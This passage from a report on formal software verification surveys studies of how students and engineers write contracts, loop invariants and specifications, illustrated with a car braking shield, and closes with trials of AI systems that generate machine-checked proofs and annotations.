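Seven of the nine teams proved their contracts completely. The other two had written their own axioms for C's memory, against the lecturers' advice, and the prover couldn't derive enough from them to finish. Writing axioms also carries the opposite risk, since the prover accepts them without proof and could prove anything from contradictory ones. Two more teams, outside these nine, chose a routine for adding large numbers in cryptography. Both completed a proof, but one proved only a limit on the size of the result.

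The 15 students who answered the survey spent a median of 18 hours each on the challenge, less than the 24 to 32 hours the lecturers had planned. Twelve of them found Why3 as hard to learn as a new programming language or slightly harder, and three found it considerably harder.

The students had the most trouble with loop invariants. Some were surprised that Why3 couldn't find simple invariants itself, or that an invariant must hold even if the loop never runs. Others wrote a contradictory lemma, which made every later goal succeed, so they seemed to have only one goal left. The students found counterexamples helpful only in simple cases. They considered the method too slow for ordinary software but suitable for selected parts of safety-critical programs, and a shield is such a part.

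The result shows that people with a computing degree can learn to prove a short function in weeks, but not that they could do it without lecturers correcting their exercises and giving hints. Translating C was the second-hardest part. Frama-C users don't have to translate it, but they do have to deal with C's memory directly. `strlcat` also has a known purpose, so nobody had to decide what joining two strings should mean. Someone specifying a shield for a car has to decide when the car should brake.

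### AutoProof in two classrooms

AutoProof is a contract verifier for the programming language Eiffel. *The AutoProof Verifier* (Furia, Poskitt and Tschannen, 2015) reports on a graduate course at ETH Zürich in which nine groups of up to three students wrote and verified two sorting algorithms. Unlike the Radboud students, these students had learned Hoare-style reasoning first.

To verify a sorting algorithm fully, the students had to prove that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input. Six groups did this for quick sort and five for bucket sort, counting three groups that relied on a lemma they couldn't prove. Two groups for each algorithm proved only that the output is in order, which is too weak because a list of zeros is also in order.

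Three groups wrote contradictory specifications, and AutoProof accepted their code because no input satisfied the preconditions. One group required that no other object own the array, while another annotation stated that the enclosing object did own it. Two groups' contradictions were isolated and easy to repair, but the third group's were so extensive that nothing could be saved. AutoProof had no smoke tests at the time. Furia and colleagues write that they have learned to distrust a difficult proof that suddenly succeeds, while students may take it for progress.

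They also tried AutoProof themselves on existing programs not written with verification in mind. A simple board game with about 165 lines of code needed 101 lines of annotations, up from 20, and they proved all of it. For a transport library of about 1,220 lines, they verified 78% of the routines. In the more complicated programs, their biggest problem was writing frame conditions, which state which objects each routine may change. They concluded that complex frame conditions can't be added as an afterthought. The braking shield's frame clause is easy to write because the shield changes only one variable, but writing one for a shield inside a large existing program could be much harder.

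Khazeev, Mazzara and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Broader Acceptance Of Formal Verification Tools*, studied people closer to working developers. Their 22 participants were master's students at Russia's Innopolis University, which requires at least three years of industrial experience for this degree. After one introductory lecture on AutoProof, each student chose two exercises from an online tutorial and had to add annotations to code that was already complete.

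| Exercise | Attempts | Fully verified |
|---|---|---|
| Clock with hours, minutes and seconds | 17 | 11 |
| Linear search | 19 | 10 |
| Binary search | 5 | 2 |
| Two sorting algorithms | 3 | 1 |

The students who verified the clock took three hours on average, but the fastest needed 19 minutes and the slowest ten and a half hours. Those who failed gave up within three hours. Solutions were available online, so some students may have succeeded with help. The assignment also didn't count towards a grade, which may have made giving up easier.

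Khazeev and colleagues counted the problems that students couldn't overcome. Loop invariants blocked them nine times. Postconditions, frame conditions and AutoProof's mathematical descriptions of data each blocked them seven times, and preconditions twice. In the clock exercise, students wrote a postcondition for advancing the seconds but forgot to state what happens to the hours. They could discover this omission because each exercise came with a second class that used the first, and the second class's proof failed.

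The researchers conclude that an ordinary programmer can't use AutoProof in its current state. Some of the difficulty may be specific to this tool. For instance, most participants in *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (2025) reported no significant trouble understanding Dafny's frame clauses.

### Coding first or building the proof in steps

Selvaraj and colleagues blamed part of their trouble at Zenuity on writing code first and adding contracts afterwards. *Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification* (Runge, Thüm and colleagues, 2020) compared this order of work with starting from the contract. Ten students from a software quality course used two tools they already knew. With KeY, they wrote a Java program and then tried to prove it correct. With CorC, they built the program from its contract in steps, such as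 adding a loop or an assignment. Each step has its own proof obligation, so a failed proof narrows the problem to a small part of the program.

The researchers supplied the preconditions and postconditions, and each of the two tasks had a 30-minute limit. One task was to find the position of the largest number in a list, which is almost the same problem as `min_gap` in the braking shield. The other was to compute a quotient and remainder without the division operator.

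| Tool | Programs | Correct code | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeY, proof after coding | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| CorC, stepwise construction | 10 | 4 | 3 |

Most participants could write the loop but not its invariant. In the search task, a typical invariant did not specify which numbers the loop had already examined. In `min_gap`, the invariant `lowest_so_far` specifies this.

Runge and colleagues examined 347 intermediate versions of the programs. When a proof failed, many participants changed correct code instead of repairing the invariant. A correct program went through up to ten other correct versions, and several people repeatedly switched between running the loop forwards and backwards. One CorC user turned a correct program into an incorrect one. A developer who gets an unhelpful verification result may therefore break a working shield while trying to satisfy the verifier.

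The study had only ten participants, so it can't establish which method is better. Six had worked as industry programmers for three to seven years. Most participants thought CorC was better for avoiding or fixing errors, but their preferences between CorC and KeY were almost evenly divided, partly because KeY uses familiar Java syntax. The short time limit probably explains some of the gap between these results and Radboud's.

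A newer Dafny study also found that short sessions are difficult. Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, gave 14 master's students two problems, each with a 30-minute limit. The students had just finished the Dafny part of their course. Without help, they averaged 9.36 points out of 20, five passed, and one wrote no code. With access to ChatGPT, the average rose to 17.39 and everyone passed.

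The scores include partial credit, so a pass doesn't mean that the program verified. Each problem had one part with a given contract and another in which students had to write the contract from an English description. In the second part, only two of the 14 got a fully verified solution from ChatGPT without doing substantial work themselves, and students with ChatGPT scored about three points lower on the specification than on the code. Carreira and colleagues also report that in *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025), access to ChatGPT did not improve the correctness of students' specifications in another notation, the B-Method. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, but the unaided scores remain a useful measure of how hard Dafny is for beginners.

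None of these studies tested working developers on Frama-C or SPARK. Jain, Misu and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Proof?*, recorded people writing proofs in Verus and a similar language, F\*, but all eight participants were experts.

### Will the blue team always win?

Someone also has to judge whether a specification is the right one. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested how well people can do this with signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for how values may change over time. In STL, the operator G means "always" and F means "at some time", and each can have a time range. For example, F[0,20](at flag) requires a robot to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps.

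In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people about a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the stationary red players. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification for blue's plans, and had to decide whether blue would always win with a plan that met the specification, whether it might lose, or whether no plan could meet the specification. For example, blue might lose if the specification required it to fetch the flag but allowed a path through a red player.

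A shield's designer faces a similar question and also can't answer it with a few good examples, because every command the contract allows must keep the car in the recoverable set.

The average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The paper gives no chance level. Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so calling every specification valid would have scored about 50%. Participants did lean towards this answer. They were right more than half the time when a specification was valid, but less than half the time when it allowed blue to lose. In a safety review, this bias would let dangerous specifications through.

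Translating the symbols into English or presenting the specification as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. Accuracy was weakly correlated with familiarity with formal methods (0.28). But the 13 people most familiar with them were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. A company therefore couldn't rely on a trained reviewer's confidence to decide which contracts need another review.

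Siu and colleagues also searched for papers that call temporal logic easy for people to interpret. None of the 25 relevant papers had tested this on anyone other than the authors. Earlier experiments with the specification language Z found that years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did.

In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement by making them work through examples. They recruited 55 people for a similar game with only two answers, valid or invalid, so guessing would be right about half the time. The control group just answered. The other participants had to draw three winning paths that met the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". For some of them, a program also checked whether each path met the specification.

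| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Neither the differences between the groups nor the effect of familiarity with formal methods was significant. The analysis left out eight people who had given up, so the average for everyone who started may be lower. The second game also had fewer possible answers, so the rise from 45% to 65% doesn't show that people improved between the studies.

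The paths help explain why the extra work achieved so little. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that met it. They understood the rules well enough to follow them, but they had looked at winning paths and missed the losing ones. One participant's better method was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A shield's safety proof makes the same assumption when it covers every command the learned controller could issue.

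A grid with motionless opponents is much simpler than a road, but its specifications were longer than the shield's. Those in the follow-up contained 43 to 97 symbols, while the shield's braking rule is a single inequality. An engineer who knows braking distances might also judge that inequality better than someone judges a specification for an unfamiliar game. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who know the subject of the specification.

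The rules for winning were precise in both experiments, so a computer could have answered the questions. The researchers used winning to represent intentions that nobody has written down. A shield's designer can likewise leave the braking rule to a prover, but must still choose the plant model and safety property.

### Small words with large effects

Linear temporal logic, which Ung and colleagues used for some of Scania's steering requirements, has similar operators without the time ranges. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began studying it after two of them attended a robotics talk where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to the logic. They asked students and experienced researchers to translate short statements about coloured lights or a toy locomotive between English and linear temporal logic, in both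 directions.

| Group | Wrong when writing formulas | Wrong when reading formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, a year later | 47% | 24% |

Writing specifications was harder than reading them in every group. The researchers' error rate for writing is based on only two questions per person, but most of the researchers worked in formal methods, and they still made some of the same mistakes as the students.

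The most common mistake people made when writing formulas was to leave out "always". Without it, the formula "if red is on, blue is on" applies only to the first moment. Function contracts leave less room for this mistake, because a postcondition applies to every call. Another common mistake was to write a correct condition about the wrong moment. This can easily happen in a contract, for example if a developer writes `gap[j]` where `\old(gap[j])` is needed.

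Many students also misread "until". In this logic, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, but they accepted cases where y never happened. Scania required a variable to stay false until the speed signal recovers. Using the standard "until" operator here would also require the signal to recover, which a steering module can't guarantee.

People still misunderstand some requirements when they are written in restricted English instead of logical symbols. *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, tested how people understand sentence patterns that a computer can translate into logic, such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second". The participants were mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, many with contacts in the car industry. For each of 17 patterns, they looked at four timing diagrams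 and decided whether each one met the requirement.

The 26 people with no training in the patterns answered 75% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the ten with some training. The difference was not significant, and guessing would give 50%. Experience with formal logic was strongly linked to better answers, but experience with requirements engineering had no significant effect. Henkel and colleagues deliberately included many awkward cases, so people would probably make fewer mistakes with everyday requirements.

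Participants did worst on the phrase "once R becomes satisfied" when R was already true at the start of the diagram. No more than 17% correctly answered any one of the four questions about this case. The formal meaning requires R to change from false to true, but most people treated the start as if R had just become true. For example, suppose a car must brake once somebody presses the stop button. If the button is already down when the system starts, most readers would expect the car to brake, but under the formal meaning it doesn't have to.

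Participants also struggled when two events happened at the same time. If R and S are both true from the beginning, the requirement that S follow R within one second is met, but only 47% recognised this. Many apparently expected a delay between cause and effect.

### Judging a postcondition

Function contracts are not written in temporal logic, and the closest test of contracts themselves is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), in which 86 participants read short functions with postconditions. For each function, the researchers had prepared one postcondition that described its behaviour correctly and one that did not. They told participants to assume that the code was correct and asked whether the postcondition matched it. The participants judged poorly and were overconfident, much like the trained people in the capture-the-flag study.

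This task is easier than reviewing a real contract in one respect, because the code serves as a reference, whereas a shield's code may contain the same mistake as its contract. But a reviewer of a braking rule could look up braking distances and try out numbers.

Asking people to rate a specification is a weaker test, because a specification can be easy to read and still omit an important case. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in ACSL and Frama-C rated 70 pairs of functions and specifications on a scale from one to five. They gave the tool's output good marks for clarity and for capturing the intended function.

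Several studies contain evidence that people confuse a conditional statement with its converse. One of the experienced students in Khazeev's study thought that, for a search, saying a result of 0 means the value is absent was the same as saying an absent value gives a result of 0, and complained that AutoProof treated the two differently. In the study of English patterns, 36% of participants thought that "if R holds, then S holds as well" forbids S from being true on its own.

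The braking shield's postcondition `brake` has this form. A reader who confuses the two directions could think it already rules out unnecessary braking and delete `pass` as redundant.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a Dafny specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong" but that was incomplete. An automated check found the gap by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected them. The corrected version uses "if and only if". Across the evaluation, such checks found three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the reviewers had missed.

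A developer could use the same check on the shield. On a clear road with a command of 1,000, the correct output is 1,000. If the check changes the output to −5,000 and the contract accepts it, `pass` is missing. The developer has to know the right output for a few inputs, but doesn't have to interpret the formula.

### Stuck proofs and unnoticed mistakes

In these studies, people fully verified between 25% and 78% of the programs they attempted and correctly judged between 45% and 79% of specifications or examples. These ranges can't be compared directly, because people can get about half of yes-or-no questions right by guessing but can't complete a proof that way. For example, people who knew 30% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 65%.

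The AutoProof exercises give a better comparison, because the same people had to write contracts and prove them. Khazeev and colleagues counted 33 unsolved problems, of which 24 concerned verification, such as invariants and frame conditions, and nine concerned preconditions and postconditions. So people got stuck more often on the proof. But this count includes only the mistakes that stopped them. A postcondition that is too weak doesn't stop anyone unless other code relies on it, and three groups at ETH wrote contradictory specifications that helped their proofs succeed.

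Time also seems to help more with proofs than with judgements. Runge's participants had 30 minutes per task and verified a quarter of their programs. Most of the Radboud teams succeeded after several weeks of teaching and about 18 hours of work per person. The tools and tasks also differed, so time may not be the only reason. In the second capture-the-flag study, people who spent twice as long on their judgements were not significantly more accurate.

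The evidence therefore suggests that developers more often have trouble proving a given property than judging whether it is correct, but that mistakes in judging it are more dangerous. A developer who can't find the invariant for `min_gap` knows the work is unfinished and can ask for help, whereas one who approves the faulty 42 m braking rule gets a completed proof and no sign of the error. No study has yet given the same developers both tasks on the same program, which would be the most direct way to measure the difference.

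## Interviews, surveys and forum questions from users of verifiers

The students in the classroom experiments were mostly beginners working on short exercises. Two 2025 studies, one at ETH Zurich and one at the University of Porto, covered a wider group, including people who verify software for a living. Several companies have also described what it took to use verifiers on their own products.

### Interviews at ETH Zurich

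Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people who verify software, for about an hour each. They asked everyone to describe one success and one failure, then asked which parts of the work were hardest and what prevents wider use. They left out one interview because the person had no experience with deductive verification, so their counts are out of 29.

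Fourteen of the interviewees were students, mostly doctoral, 13 were senior researchers, and only three called themselves software developers or proof engineers. Seventeen had helped build a tool they used. Almost all the interviews covered industrial projects, but Brugger and colleagues acknowledge that this group may be too optimistic about verification.

The counts show how many people raised a topic, not how many would have agreed that it was a challenge if asked. Only two named loop invariants as a fundamental challenge, but somebody who writes invariants every week may no longer think of them as difficult. Eight people named quantifiers, the "for every" and "there exists" statements that also appear in the invariants of `min_gap`. A solver has to choose which values to try in such a statement, and a bad choice can leave it searching until it times out.

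### What the answers mean for a shield

Nineteen interviewees said that verification takes a lot of expertise, and 12 said that the tools have a steep learning curve. A company that wants to verify one shield of a few dozen lines could hire a specialist, which is easier than training a whole department. But someone there would still have to understand the contracts after the specialist left.

Twelve people mentioned the work of keeping proofs up to date as code changes, and four said that verification suits code that changes little. A shield fits this description better than most software, since retraining the network doesn't affect the shield's proof.

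The shield has to change when the vehicle does. Suppose new tyres reduce the guaranteed braking rate from 5 to 4 m/s². The rule in the C program becomes

v² + 1200v + 120,000 ≤ 8000d,

and the required gap at 20 m/s grows from 42.8 to 53.0 m. If the developer updates the code but forgets the predicate, the proof fails and exposes the mistake. If nobody tells the developer about the tyres, the old proof still succeeds.

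Eleven interviewees said that verification without well-defined requirements is either infeasible or of little use. The braking rule is defined well enough, but a goal such as "do not endanger pedestrians" is not.

Eight people named the boundary between verified and unverified code as a major challenge. Code that calls a verified function may violate its preconditions, and a verified function may rely on a library whose contract nobody has proved. The shield's contract assumes nothing about the network's command, so the software around the network is a bigger concern than the command itself. If that software runs in the same process as the shield, a memory error could overwrite the list of distances. Running the shield on a separate processor would reduce this risk.

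Brugger and colleagues suggest monitoring such assumptions while the program runs. The shield could check that the list is not empty and that the speed is in range, and brake if either check fails. It can't check every assumption this way, because ordinary C has no reliable test for whether a pointer refers to valid memory.

Fifteen people found it hard to communicate with colleagues who don't know verification. For a shield, this could become a safety problem if a manager hears that it "is proved" and assumes the proof covers the camera. Interviewees recommended explaining results with concrete examples. The faulty 42 m rule is easier to discuss when everyone knows it lets the car hit the obstacle at 2.9 m/s.

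### Forum questions and a survey from Porto

*What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* uses 1,420 questions from Stack Overflow, most of them about Dafny or Frama-C. A program sorted the questions into topics by the words they contained, and the researchers read the 20 questions that best matched each topic. The final set had only 145 different questions, and about a fifth of those were unsuitable.

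Nine questions came from people who didn't know how to begin a proof. Five were about finding or writing loop invariants, and roughly five concerned the memory that code may change or read. In one of these, a Dafny loop changed the contents of an object. Dafny could not rule out that the loop had also replaced the object, so it could no longer use facts about the original. The user needed an extra invariant stating that it was still the same object. A Frama-C user had apparently forgotten `loop assigns`, a clause that `min_gap` also needs.

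The researchers then surveyed 31 users, 18 with up to three years of experience and 13 with more. Twenty (64.5%) said they had trouble designing a proof strategy the verifier would accept, and 15 (48.4%) said they had trouble completing one. Most did not report problems with loop invariants. Most of those who knew Dafny or Frama-C also felt confident about frame clauses, so the researchers concluded that the survey did not confirm these as a challenge.

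### Why the forum and the survey disagree

The forum questions and the survey disagree partly because they measure different things. Five questions show that some users get stuck on frame clauses, but not how many do. A survey answer records how users rate their own ability, often years after learning the tool. The same person could have posted a question about frame clauses in their first month and later truthfully reported no trouble with them.

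Some problems are also easier to post on a forum than others. A missing clause fits into a ten-line example, where a stranger can often spot it, but a proof that takes an hour on a company's private code is much harder to post. This probably explains why only two of the forum questions concerned timeouts, while slow tools were one of the two most common complaints in the survey's open-ended answers.

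People who answer such surveys tend to be those who kept using verifiers. The Porto team contacted students from a formal methods course, professionals they knew and contributors to Dafny, and advertised on Frama-C's mailing list. Sixteen of the 18 beginners had first encountered these languages in an optional course, so they had chosen to learn them. Someone who gave up on Frama-C after a week is unlikely to be on its mailing list, and wouldn't appear in the ETH interviews either. The AutoProof exercises at Innopolis did include people who gave up, and loop invariants were among the problems that stopped them most often.

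The survey's categories also overlap. A user who can't find a loop's invariant can't complete the proof either, and might report this as trouble with proof strategy. The ratings don't rule this out, because after correction for multiple comparisons, participants did not rate loop invariants as significantly less of a problem than proof strategy. The only difficulty they rated as significantly less serious than designing or completing a proof was writing the clause that shows a loop or recursion ends.

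For these reasons, the survey is weak evidence that a newcomer would find annotations easy, but better evidence that people who persist eventually learn to write them.

### Is the learning curve the main barrier?

Amazon engineers Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, name the steep learning curve and the need for specialised expertise as the primary barriers to formal methods in industry. According to *Formal Methods at Scale* (2019), FM@Scale's notes on a talk by Amazon's Byron Cook, the learning curve of tools such as Dafny limited them to insiders with PhDs, while Amazon wanted recent graduates to write code and prove it themselves.

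These are opinions rather than measurements, but people who introduce tools across a large company also meet the engineers who abandon them, and a survey of users would miss those engineers. Brooker and Desai write that many Amazon engineers struggled with TLA+, the mathematical modelling language that Selvaraj and colleagues tried at Zenuity. Amazon therefore looked for something more familiar and adopted P, a language in which engineers describe a system as communicating state machines.

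Users' difficulties with proofs don't seem to come only from inexperience. In the Porto survey, beginners and experienced users differed significantly on only one of seven difficulties, again the clause for showing that a loop or recursion ends. That difference could be due to chance. If there were no real differences, at least one of seven independent comparisons would still produce a result this strong about 17% of the time. A survey of 31 people could also miss real differences, so it can't show that experience makes no difference.

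The ETH interviews show more clearly what experts still find difficult. Twelve of the 29 named the proof itself as one of the hardest parts. Much of this work is deciding how to divide a proof into pieces and which facts to give the solver, skills that learning the syntax of loop invariants doesn't teach. One person described having to hide information from the solver because too much makes it "choke".

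Slow or uninformative solvers frustrate people at every level. Sixteen ETH interviewees were concerned about performance, and one called it unbearable to wait more than 30 seconds for useful feedback. Eight said errors were difficult to identify, and one interviewee said it was hard to tell a bug in the code from a problem with the solver. In the Porto survey, poor error messages tied with slow tools as the most common complaint in participants' own words, and 84% thought it important for tools to show readable counterexamples. Better feedback would also make learning easier, so part of what people call the learning curve may be due to flaws in the tools.

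Users also have trouble with specifications. Seven ETH interviewees found requirements hard to express formally, and five found it hard to choose a specification strong enough to be useful but weak enough to prove. Brugger and colleagues were surprised that writing the specification, rather than completing the proof, was the bottleneck in some projects. The Porto survey was unlikely to reveal this because its prepared questions covered proofs, installation and language features, but not whether a property was the right one.

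Ten ETH interviewees brought up the balance of costs and benefits, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". But 22 said that whether verification is worthwhile depends partly on how critical the software is. Shields are good candidates on both counts, because they are small and a mistake in one could kill somebody. Brooker and Desai similarly say that proofs can be worth the significant investment for Amazon's critical security boundaries. One of these boundaries separates customers' virtual machines from the computer they run on. Engineers proved that its key properties hold whatever a virtual machine does, much as a shield's proof has to hold whatever command the network outputs.

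### Training and staffing in companies

The French company Thales tried SPARK in 2016 and 2017 with engineers who knew Ada but not formal methods. Dross, Foliard and colleagues (2019), in *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder*, report that one experiment included two days of training and 20 days of consulting, while the other relied on self-training and online support. Two of the report's nine authors work for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, but it includes failures as well as successes. The first experiment covered four tasks:

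| Task | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Convert about 300,000 lines of Ada to SPARK | 5 person-days planned | Not finished in time |
| Write contracts for a numerical routine of under 10 lines | About ten times as long as setting up its tests, which took under an hour | Postcondition not provable |
| Prove one property about buffer overflows in generated code | 2 person-days, after earlier work to remove run-time errors | Proved |
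| Prove safety properties of state machines in 7,000 lines of code | Under 1 person-day to rule out run-time errors, and under 1 more to write contracts | Proved |

The shortest program caused the most trouble for its size. The engineer had written a postcondition stating that a time value must increase, but adding a small floating-point number to a very large one can leave the large one unchanged. Even a weaker postcondition, that the time must not decrease, could not be proved without further assumptions about the inputs. Thales decided not to pursue such proofs for numerical calculations in the near future.

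The state machines needed no loop invariants or intermediate assertions. A Simplex shield contains both logic that resembles a state machine, which chooses between the network and the fallback, and a numerical calculation, the braking rule. Using whole numbers, as the C example does, avoids the rounding problem that the Thales engineer could not solve. The quick result on the state machines also depended on help from AdaCore's engineers, who worked alongside those from Thales.

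In the second experiment, during a six-month internship, Thales rewrote cryptographic software in SPARK. The intern's proofs inside loops often failed because the contracts of the functions called there were too weak, and this cause was not obvious. After contracts were added where needed, the tools could prove 90% of one program automatically. Dross et al. suggest that colleagues review the code the tools can't prove.

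Altran UK, which helped develop SPARK, has learned from longer experience to match the effort to the risk. It normally proves at least that code has no run-time errors. For more critical software it considers proving key properties too, such as that a lift never moves with its doors open, and it proves complete behaviour only for the most critical systems. A shield would need a proof of at least one key property, because a program without run-time errors can still brake too late.

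The most favourable account of training comes from a vendor's marketing case study, AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, though it quotes named engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA. After a three-month trial in 2018, NVIDIA had five developers trained in SPARK. By the second quarter of 2022 it had more than 50, out of over 25,000 employees, and had replaced AdaCore's courses with its own. One manager had expected development to take twice as long as in C, but called the actual delay "a minor annoyance" when teams chose small, isolated components. Another engineer described his first attempts to prove non-trivial algorithms as "disastrous".

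AdaCore gives no figures for the length of the courses, the cost or the number of people who gave up. The case study also counts both ruling out run-time errors and proving that a program does what its designers intended as successes. Several of the teams wanted SPARK mainly for the first, which requires far fewer contracts.

Airbus uses Frama-C and gives part of the work to its designers. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues explain in *Formalise to automate* that the company is rewriting its design documents in precise languages that tools can process. According to the Airbus slides *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (2020), a tool translates each function's contract into ACSL, and Frama-C then tries to prove the C function correct. This is fully automatic most of the time, but users usually have to supply loop annotations because unrolling a loop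 into separate steps seldom works.

### The cost of keeping proofs working

Amazon's experience shows how much work maintenance can take on a larger program. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon spent four years replacing the program that decides who may access data in its cloud. The team included Rustan Leino, who created Dafny, so unfamiliarity with the tool doesn't explain its difficulties. The team wrote 2,751 lines of Dafny for the program itself and more than 13,000 lines of specifications, proofs and descriptions of Java's libraries.

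As the program grew, most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, sometimes delaying releases by up to 14 days. The team started measuring each proof's instability by running the solver with different random seeds and comparing how much work each run took. If the amounts varied widely, a small change might break the proof. The team then rewrote the worst proofs so that the solver received only the definitions it needed. This reduced the number of unstable proof obligations from 41 to 4, but in one part of the program the proofs grew from 300 lines to 1,100.

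A shield has far fewer obligations, and its developers could run the same test with different seeds in minutes. They should do so because even a small monitor can be affected. For Lola's flight-phase monitor, only four of ten verification runs succeeded.

Maintenance can also be a reason to use proofs. In *Testing or Formal Verification*, Moy and Ledinot report that replacing some tests with proofs was cost-effective at Airbus and Dassault-Aviation because it made maintenance easier and saved time on repeated work. Moy works for AdaCore, which sells verification tools, but the result is plausible for aircraft software, which needs extensive verification whether or not proofs are used. A team that would otherwise do little testing would save less by using proofs.

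Amazon also kept testing after the proofs were complete. It ran the new program alongside the old one on real requests and compared their answers. This exposed seven differences, all caused by inaccurate or incomplete specifications. In one case, the team had decided to ignore milliseconds in dates, but the old program used them, and this could change whether somebody got access.

The old program supplied the expected answer for every request, but a new shield would have no such reference. A company could still run the shield on recorded drives and examine every moment when it would have braked but the human driver did not. This would be a good way to find unnecessary braking, but less useful for finding braking that comes too late, because ordinary drives contain few moments that close to a collision.

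## Trials of AI systems that write contracts and proofs

Annotations and stuck proofs took up much of the effort in the company projects, and AI systems can now do a lot of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Verifying real software used to take experts years, but this project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

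The properties came from fuzz tests, which are short programs that call a library with large numbers of random inputs and report any failure. The libraries already had such tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, so whoever wrote the tests had in effect chosen the properties. Anthropic restated the expected outcome of each test as a property of the compiled program: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs for 239 of these test programs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000 lines per program. That is far more than anyone could review, but nobody has to review them because the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, checked every step.

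The proofs apply only to a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a modelled Linux system and a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover other kinds of bug. Claude also patched bugs it found, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. For some tests, it did not find a proof.

For a shield, a proof of this kind rules out the same errors as WP's checks for invalid memory access and overflow. It would not expose the faulty 42 m braking rule, because a program with that rule runs without errors even though the car hits the obstacle. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) similarly notes that, in software generally, logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work, rarely cause failures that automated tools detect.

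A developer could prove more with the method by adding an assertion to the test. The test would get a command from the shield, calculate the car's speed and gap one period later, and assert that the car can still stop. Proving that this assertion never fails would establish the braking rule, provided the developer had supplied a realistic braking rate.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proved program-specific properties of code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. People guided an AI agent in writing the specification, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if the kernel of the Lean proof assistant checked it against the approved specification. The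 agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. Cryptographers had already defined forward secrecy, but the designer of a new shield may have to define the required property from scratch.

### Proposing and checking annotations

Both projects used proof assistants, but language models can also write function contracts and loop invariants. *AutoACSL* describes a system that does this for C programs in a loop:

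1. A conventional program analyses the C code and lists its arithmetic operations, loops and return values.
2. A language model receives the code and this list, and proposes annotations.
3. Frama-C tries to prove them.
4. If Frama-C reports a syntax error or an unproved obligation, the system adds the report to the next prompt, and the language model tries again.
5. The loop ends when Frama-C proves everything, when the results stop improving, or after a set number of failed attempts. If no version is fully proved, the system keeps the one with the highest share of proved obligations.

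Suppose the language model proposes these annotations for the loop in `min_gap`, the function that finds the nearest obstacle for the braking shield:

```c
/*@ loop invariant 1 <= i < n;
    loop invariant \forall integer j; 0 <= j < i ==> m <= gap[j];
    loop assigns i, m;
    loop variant n - i; */
```

The first invariant makes the common mistake, mentioned earlier, of copying the loop condition. A sample prompt in *AutoACSL* even suggests such a bound, `0 <= i < size`, for a similar loop. Frama-C can't prove the invariant, so the failed obligations go back to the language model, which changes `<` to `<=`.

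In the second round both invariants hold, but the postcondition `entry` fails because nothing establishes that m is one of the distances in the list. It passed in the first round because the wrong invariant required i < n, while the end of the loop implied i ≥ n, and the solver could prove any postcondition from this contradiction. A proof of a postcondition is therefore unreliable until every invariant it depends on has been proved. In the third round the language model adds the missing invariant, and every proof succeeds.

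If an invariant is false, its own proof obligations fail, and if it is true but too weak, such as `0 <= i`, the postcondition remains unproved. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is among the best uses of language models because the proof checker will reject any nonsense they invent. This argument assumes a small, verified checker. Frama-C relies on a larger program and on SMT solvers, so an AI that tries thousands of variants has more chances to hit a bug in the verifier.

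This checking ensures only that the shield's own postconditions are true of the code. No later proof fails if they are too weak or, like the 42 m rule, repeat a mistake in the code.

### What the AI received and what it wrote

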